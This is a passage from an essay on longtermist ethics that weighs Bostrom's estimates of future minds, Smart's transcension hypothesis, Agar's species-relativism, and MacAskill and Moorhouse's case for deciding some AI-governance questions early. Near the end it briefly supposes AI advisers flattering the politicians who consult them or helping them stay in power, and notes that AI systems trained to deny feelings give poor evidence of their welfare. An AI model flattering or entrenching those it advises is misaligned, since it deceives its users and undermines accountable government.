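| Kind of mind | Alive at once, one star | Alive at once, supercluster |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 10¹⁰ | 10²³ |
| Simulated, at Bostrom's computing speed | 10²⁵ | 10³⁸ |
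| Simulated, at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10⁴⁶ |

With dense computing, a single star could support a hundred times as many simulated minds as a whole supercluster could support biological humans. The stakes would therefore be enormous even if a civilization never left its home star. But a civilization that spread through the supercluster could use equally dense computers at every star, and would have 10¹³ times as many minds as one that stayed home.

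Bostrom's practical conclusion still holds after this change of scale. He argued that people who want to maximize future value should care much more about avoiding extinction than about settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of that length. The comparison doesn't depend on the number of stars, so it would give much the same result for a civilization that spent a billion years around the Sun.

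In the last step of transcension, a civilization would enter a black hole and give up nearly all the computing that the same matter could have done outside. On Bostrom's way of counting, that loss would be a catastrophe, and anyone who took Smart's forecast seriously would have a reason to try to talk our descendants out of entering.

Someone who is unsure about transcension can't use it to reduce the stakes much either. If a person is 99 percent sure that civilizations turn inward, the remaining 1 percent chance still contributes an expected 10³⁶ minds at Bostrom's computing speed, about a hundred billion times as many as the 99 percent chance does. By a strict calculation of expected value, this person should plan almost entirely for a future they consider very unlikely, which is the same weakness that Pascal's wager has.

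Some philosophers think that improving people's lives matters but creating additional happy people does not, so the larger figures matter little to them. Smart expects inner space to bring greater "interiority", by which he means richer simulation, feeling and consciousness. If that is what matters, a few closely connected minds might be worth more than a supercluster of scattered ones. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to weigh the number of minds against their interiority, so transcension makes the stakes harder to compare, though it does not make them small.

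### Whether development can be trusted

Smart's idea of developmental immunity also seems to weaken the case for caution. If civilizations become steadily more robust as they mature, ours may need little help from planners. Smart adds that advanced networks grow "increasingly good" because the ethics and empathy that hold them together strengthen as the networks become more complex. He concedes that there is little science today to prove or disprove this.

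Such confidence would have to be nearly complete to make much difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of ruin in the coming century is 0.1 percent if Smart is right and 10 percent if he is wrong. Someone who is 90 percent sure that he is right should put the overall risk at

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that he is wrong.

The immunity might also protect a network rather than us in particular. Smart thinks life has always favoured the success of networks over that of individuals or groups. When a reader objected that western civilization took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome, he answered that it was not much of a fall for the network, though many people who lived through it would have disagreed. A universe full of civilizations could be very robust in this sense even if ours failed.

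Embryos also develop reliably because cells detect and repair damage. People who look for dangers and try to prevent them do some of that work in a civilization, so a civilization that stopped taking precautions because it trusted its own development would become less robust.

Smart doesn't recommend that anyone stop planning. In *Humanity Rising*, he writes that his view of the universe brings "new moral responsibilities", which include helping development along and widening people's choices. He also thinks imagining dystopias and working out how to prevent them is as important as having positive visions. At a Royal Society conference in 2010, he heard a debate on whether to send messages to other stars. The Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev had been sending them since 1999 without asking permission, because he believed that any civilization able to receive them would be morally better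 than ours. Smart shares much of that belief but sided with David Brin, who wanted an international debate before anyone sent more.

### Judging posthuman lives

To steer toward a good future, people also need some idea of what would be good in it. This may be difficult if posthumans value things that we can't appreciate.

Bostrom thinks we can aim at values we don't yet understand. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A person who has never heard music could have reason to want to hear it. Bostrom argues that some posthuman ways of living may likewise already be valuable by our own standards, although nobody alive has experienced them.

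In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. On this view, posthumans could live very well by their own standards, and humans would still have no reason to want to become like them. Agar later made a related point using the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with contented duplicates who see no reason to change back. He argued that the duplicates' contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to join them.

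Agar has found a gap in Bostrom's argument. A person might have to become posthuman to be fully acquainted with posthuman life, and it would then be unclear whether any approval came from the original person or a replacement. Changing in small steps doesn't entirely solve this, because each version of a person might approve of the next even if the first would have been horrified by the last.

But Agar's argument would rule out too much if applied to every large change. Few six-year-olds would choose an adult's conversation over a child's games, yet growing up is not a mistake. Agar could answer that growing up is a normal part of human life, but that fact about our species doesn't show that we should limit ourselves to changes that are normal for humans.

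We may learn little by asking the new minds whether their lives are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that companies will have a commercial motive to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny having feelings whether or not they have any. If such a system said it was satisfied, that would be poor evidence of its welfare.

People today can judge which futures would be bad more reliably than which would be best. They don't need to imagine the best posthuman experiences to object to a future in which a tyrant rules forever or vast numbers of minds suffer. If they can prevent such outcomes, they can leave much of the choice between good futures to others who will know more.

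### What has to happen early

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how much people can postpone. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast, so that the United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. In such a period, people would have to make many decisions that are hard to reverse while thinking no faster than they do now.

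Some people conclude that only one problem needs attention in advance, which is making superintelligence share human aims. If that fails, nothing else matters, and if it succeeds, the superintelligence can solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems but not for others:

| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to stop a small group from using AI to seize a country | early | the group could do it before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence |
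| Rules for autonomous weapons and for resources in space | early | countries are setting precedents now |
| Who will hold office and run AI companies | early | replacing them can take months or years |
| Whether rival powers will share what they gain | early | the winner will have little reason to agree afterwards |
| Which new drugs to test | later | AI will soon search much faster than people |
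| How to handle nanotechnology and ways of altering people's preferences | mostly later | both will probably arrive late |

Bargaining between rivals is the clearest example of why timing matters. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of winning a race for all resources, and values resources in proportion to their square root. A guaranteed 20 percent share is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. The country should prefer the guarantee, and its rival may too, but only while neither knows who will win, because the winner can keep everything.

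People could postpone the decision to settle other stars, but only if they act early to keep it open. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever settled a star system first could probably defend it, so the first division of the stars might last indefinitely. They therefore suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time.

Such an agreement would sacrifice little by Bostrom's reckoning. A century's delay is one ten-millionth of a billion years, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by slightly more than one in ten million. If Smart is right and everyone eventually turns inward, the delay would sacrifice even less. But a ban would face the same difficulty as Smart's hypothesis, because a single group that expanded anyway could settle the galaxy.

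Leaving decisions to later agents also works only if those agents want to decide well. AI advisers more intelligent than any human might flatter the politicians who consult them, or help those politicians stay in power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to work out now how AI advisers should behave and who should have access to them.

Complex cluelessness affects some of their own proposals. To make the period of fastest change easier to manage, they suggest both regulations that would slow AI development and speeding up progress in algorithms now, so that fewer improvements remain for AI to make in a rush later. Both suggestions are reasonable, and it is hard to tell which would help more.

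Other proposals depend less on knowing which dangers will arise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these are especially useful against problems nobody has thought of yet. Governments could make it easier for civil servants to use advanced AI, and researchers could build better tools for forecasting and checking arguments. People could also agree in advance on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They would then spend less time arguing about whether the explosion had started and have more time to respond.
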